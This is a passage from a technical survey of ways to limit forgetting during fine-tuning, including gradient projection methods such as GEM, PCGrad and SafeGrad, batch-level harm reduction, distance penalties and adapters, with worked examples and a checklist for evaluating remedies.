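Training on a sample can lower the total loss over a dataset while raising the loss on individual samples. For example, if it lowers two losses by 0.3 and 0.2 and raises a third by 0.4, the total falls by 0.1, and EVIC may select the sample. Protecting the third sample would require a separate limit on how much its loss can rise.

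*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) selects samples before training starts whose gradients are nearly at right angles to the gradients for the abilities to be protected. This adds no overhead during training, but the selection may become outdated as the interactions between samples change.

The order of training also matters. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups compatible domains and trains on the groups in stages. This keeps conflicting domains out of the same stage, but a later stage can still undo an earlier one, as happened when question answering followed mathematics. Replaying earlier data or briefly retraining on the damaged domain can repair that.

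Some remedies are specific to one kind of training. Preference training can filter pairs by CHES score or add a supervised term. GRPO can exempt some tokens from penalties, and SELF trains only on problems the model still gets wrong.

### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would harm a protected example. Suppose we want to train on i without raising the loss on j, but gᵢ · gⱼ is negative. We subtract a multiple of gⱼ from gᵢ:

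g̃ = gᵢ − c gⱼ.

To first order, the loss on j stays the same if g̃ · gⱼ = 0. Expanding this gives gᵢ · gⱼ − c‖gⱼ‖² = 0, so

c = (gᵢ · gⱼ)/‖gⱼ‖².

Take gᵢ = (1, 0) and gⱼ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1 and ‖gⱼ‖² is 2, so c = −½ and

g̃ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

The inner product of g̃ with gⱼ is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Its inner product with gᵢ is 0.5, compared with 1 for the original gradient, so a small step makes half as much progress on i. In general, projection keeps a fraction 1 − cos²φ of the progress, where φ is the angle between gᵢ and gⱼ, so no progress remains if they point in exactly opposite directions.

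#### Gradient Episodic Memory

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses projection to protect earlier tasks. The method stores some examples from each task and, at every step, computes the gradient of the loss on each earlier task's stored examples. If the new gradient conflicts with any of these, the method replaces it with the closest gradient that conflicts with none. Finding that gradient is a small optimization problem with one unknown per earlier task.

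The test used 20 tasks in a row, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes through each task's data, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 43%, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 40 points. With projection, average accuracy was 89%, and accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2 points. The method assumes that the stored examples represent their tasks and that the losses change almost linearly over one step.

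#### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad for training on several tasks at once. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that points against the other, then adds the results. In the example, gⱼ becomes (0, 1) and the other gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), so the update is (0.5, 1.5). Its inner products with the original gradients are 0.5 and 1, so a small step lowers both losses. The plain sum, (0, 1), would lower only the loss on j. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that PCGrad lowers both losses to first order for any two conflicting gradients that aren't exactly opposed.

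Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses and an L-smooth summed loss, PCGrad with a step size of at most 1/L reaches either the lowest summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. Training stalls at such a point, but they expect the noise from small batches to prevent this in practice.

The second result compares one PCGrad step with one step on the plain sum. It doesn't require convex losses. PCGrad is sure to reach a summed loss at least as low if three conditions hold:

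- cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)
- h ≥ ξL
- η ≥ 2/(h − ξL)

h is a lower limit on the average curvature along the plain step, and ξ is the squared length of PCGrad's update divided by that of the plain sum. Since h can't exceed L, the last two conditions require ξ to be below 1. PCGrad's step must therefore be shorter than the plain step, and the learning rate must be large enough that curvature makes the plain step overshoot. PCGrad's guaranteed advantage comes from avoiding this overshoot, which a smaller learning rate would also reduce. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad can also do better when they don't hold, as in the example above.

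With more than two tasks, removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it makes the projections in random order. Gradient Episodic Memory avoids this problem by handling all the constraints together.

#### Use in language models

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeGrad, a method for keeping a model safe when a customer's training data contains harmful answers. SafeGrad uses projection to remove any part of the customer's gradient that opposes a safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient. The cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was.

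Ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, a quarter of them harmful, led the model to give unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful test prompts. Mixing in 100 safety examples lowered this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad lowered it to 4.2%, with almost the same accuracy on the customer's task.

Projection may account for only part of the difference between the last two, because SafeGrad also adds a full-strength safety gradient at every step and uses a KL loss. If the safety and task gradients had equal length and a cosine of −0.05, the safety gradient's benefit would be 20 times the harm from the conflict, even without projection. Projection would matter more when the safety gradient is short, as it is near the start of training with a KL loss.

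*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) uses projection when training a model to forget selected material. It protects the gradient for everything the model should retain, and checks each module separately for conflict, meaning a negative inner product. This can catch conflicts that are offset by positive inner products in other modules when the whole model is checked at once. If no module has a negative inner product, the whole model can't have one.

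### What projection can't do

Projection protects only the examples whose gradients it uses, and averaging those gradients may leave some of the examples unprotected. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared PCGrad, applied to average gradients, with a method that builds a set of protected directions from the gradients of individual harmful prompts. PCGrad changed the update only when the averages conflicted, so it could miss links between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

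If average gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad does almost nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found this in a model trained both to interpret and to generate images, where PCGrad's update was practically the same as the plain sum of the gradients.

Projection also removes only the first-order increase in the loss on j. If that loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, a step of 0.1 on i in the worked example raises it by 0.105 without projection and by 0.0025 with it. Doubling the projected step to recover the lost progress on i raises the loss on j by 0.01. This is still much less than 0.105, but the increase under projection grows with the square of the step size.

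The optimizer can also undo some of the protection. Yu and colleagues pass the projected gradient to Adam, which rescales it. If gⱼ is (−2, 1) instead of (−1, 1), projecting gᵢ = (1, 0) gives (0.2, 0.4). Adam's first step lowers both weights by about η, which raises the loss on j by about η, half the increase without projection. Projecting Adam's update instead of the gradient would remove this first-order harm, but it wouldn't guarantee that the loss on i falls.

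Finally, projection needs extra gradients at every step. According to *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, training with projection often takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Reducing harm inside the batch

*Reducing Per-Sample Harm in Stochastic Optimization* (ICML 2026) looks for updates that raise the loss on as few examples in the current batch as possible. It attributes the harm both to averaging over the batch and to the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients.

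An exact solution would take too much computation, so the method reduces the problem to one unknown per example and uses only the last layer's gradients. A few iterations then give a correction that works with plain gradient descent or AdamW. The relative overhead falls as the model grows.

The method reduced harm to individual examples and improved accuracy on new images, but the tests covered only image classification. In those tests, the last layer captured the relations between per-example gradients well. It may not do so in language models, because Sadrieh and Štefánik found that gradients for different prompt wordings agreed more in the last layers than in the first. The method also protects only the current batch, so preserving old abilities would still require replay.

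### Staying close to the original model

Another approach is to penalise the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Adapters instead limit the change by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. Prashant and colleagues compared both with other methods on the invented-author facts. The table gives accuracy on the new facts, with the average change on the general tests in brackets.

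| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 (−9.6) | 83.3 (−9.0) |
| Distance penalty | 83.5 (−5.4) | 82.8 (−6.4) |
| Low-rank adapters | 82.3 (−7.4) | 82.0 (−5.3) |
| Average of old and new weights | 82.5 (−15.7) | 80.8 (−20.2) |
| FINCH | 83.3 (+0.1) | 84.3 (−1.2) |

The penalty and the adapters both reduced forgetting, but most of it remained. The comparison may slightly understate how well they work, because it used only one penalty strength and four widely spaced learning rates for the adapters.

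Averaging the old and new weights did worst, although it halves the distance from the original model. The underlying runs may have used different learning rates, so the averaged models weren't necessarily closer to the original than the others. Still, the result is a reason not to treat distance as a measure of safety. Joshi and colleagues tracked three measures of distance during training, and none distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

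The distance the weights move is a poor guide to how much other outputs change, because a larger weight change can affect them less, as in the spillover example. A KL penalty on old text measures the change in outputs directly, so it allows large weight changes that don't change those outputs.

The evidence on adapters is mixed. Prashant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which adapters reduced forgetting but learned the new domain less well. Marek and colleagues found that adapters learned less and forgot more, but they used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have disadvantaged adapters because they usually need a higher one. Adapters save memory, but they may not protect old abilities.

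### Checking that a remedy worked

1. **Choose the protected examples before training.** Put them into three groups: one that the remedy may use, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Include tasks where the model has to write an answer. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage appeared in such tasks, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

2. **Tune the ordinary method as carefully as the remedy.** Otherwise, a remedy may only be correcting a learning rate that was too high. Joshi and colleagues choose the settings with the highest sum of gain on the new task and change in old abilities. Another option is to set a limit on forgetting and choose the largest gain within it.

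3. **Compare runs at equal progress.** Save checkpoints often and compare those with the same held-out score on the new task. If one run never reaches that score, use the highest score that both reached and report the difference in their final scores.

4. **Count the examples harmed.** Record the change in loss on every protected example, then report the mean, the share that rose and the size of the largest rises. The mean alone can hide large rises on a few examples. Repeated runs with different random seeds show how large a rise can come from noise.

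5. **Test examples that the remedy never used.** Some should resemble the protected examples and others should cover unrelated subjects. If harm falls only on the examples used for replay or projection, the remedy has protected those examples but not the ability they stand for.

6. **Repeat the best run at half the learning rate.** Compare it with the original at equal progress. If the harm hardly changes, smaller steps are unlikely to remove what is left.

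A single ratio can't replace the third step. *Minifinetuning* (2025) divides the relative rise in perplexity on general text by the relative fall on the new domain, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If general perplexity rises by 4% while domain perplexity falls by 20%, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio is a useful summary, but it can be low for a run that stops early because the model has learned little and the harm hasn't yet started to grow quickly.

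Testing many settings on many abilities takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry task to narrow nine tests to three: general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts. On the other two tasks, these three tests led to the same choice of settings as all nine. In a retrospective check, a simple search over learning rates tried only 4 of the 21 settings, yet it found the best one on two tasks and came within 2.72 points of the best combined score on the third. These shortcuts work well for choosing settings, but the final test should still cover every ability that matters.

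### When to accept the conflict

No step size, projection or replay can bring both losses close to zero when two examples contradict each other, as when identical prompts have different one-word answers. Splitting the probability evenly between the two answers gives each a loss of 0.69. If one answer appears three times as often as the other, the average loss is lowest when the more frequent answer has a probability of 0.75. Its loss is then 0.29, and the other answer's loss is 1.39.

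The problem then has to be fixed in the data. If one answer is wrong or out of date, it should be removed from both the training data and the protected examples, since training is meant to raise its loss. If both are right in different circumstances, the prompt should specify which apply. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do this by giving the model a task description along with the input. If the disagreement is real, for example because people prefer different answers, someone has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

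Training a copy of the model on both targets together can test whether they are compatible. If both losses become low, the model can satisfy both targets, and the harm came from the way it was trained. If they don't, the targets may contradict each other, or the model may be too small. Marek and colleagues showed the effect of limited capacity in a model with 6 million parameters. After pre-training on 20 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it had little capacity left, and every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with a KL penalty.
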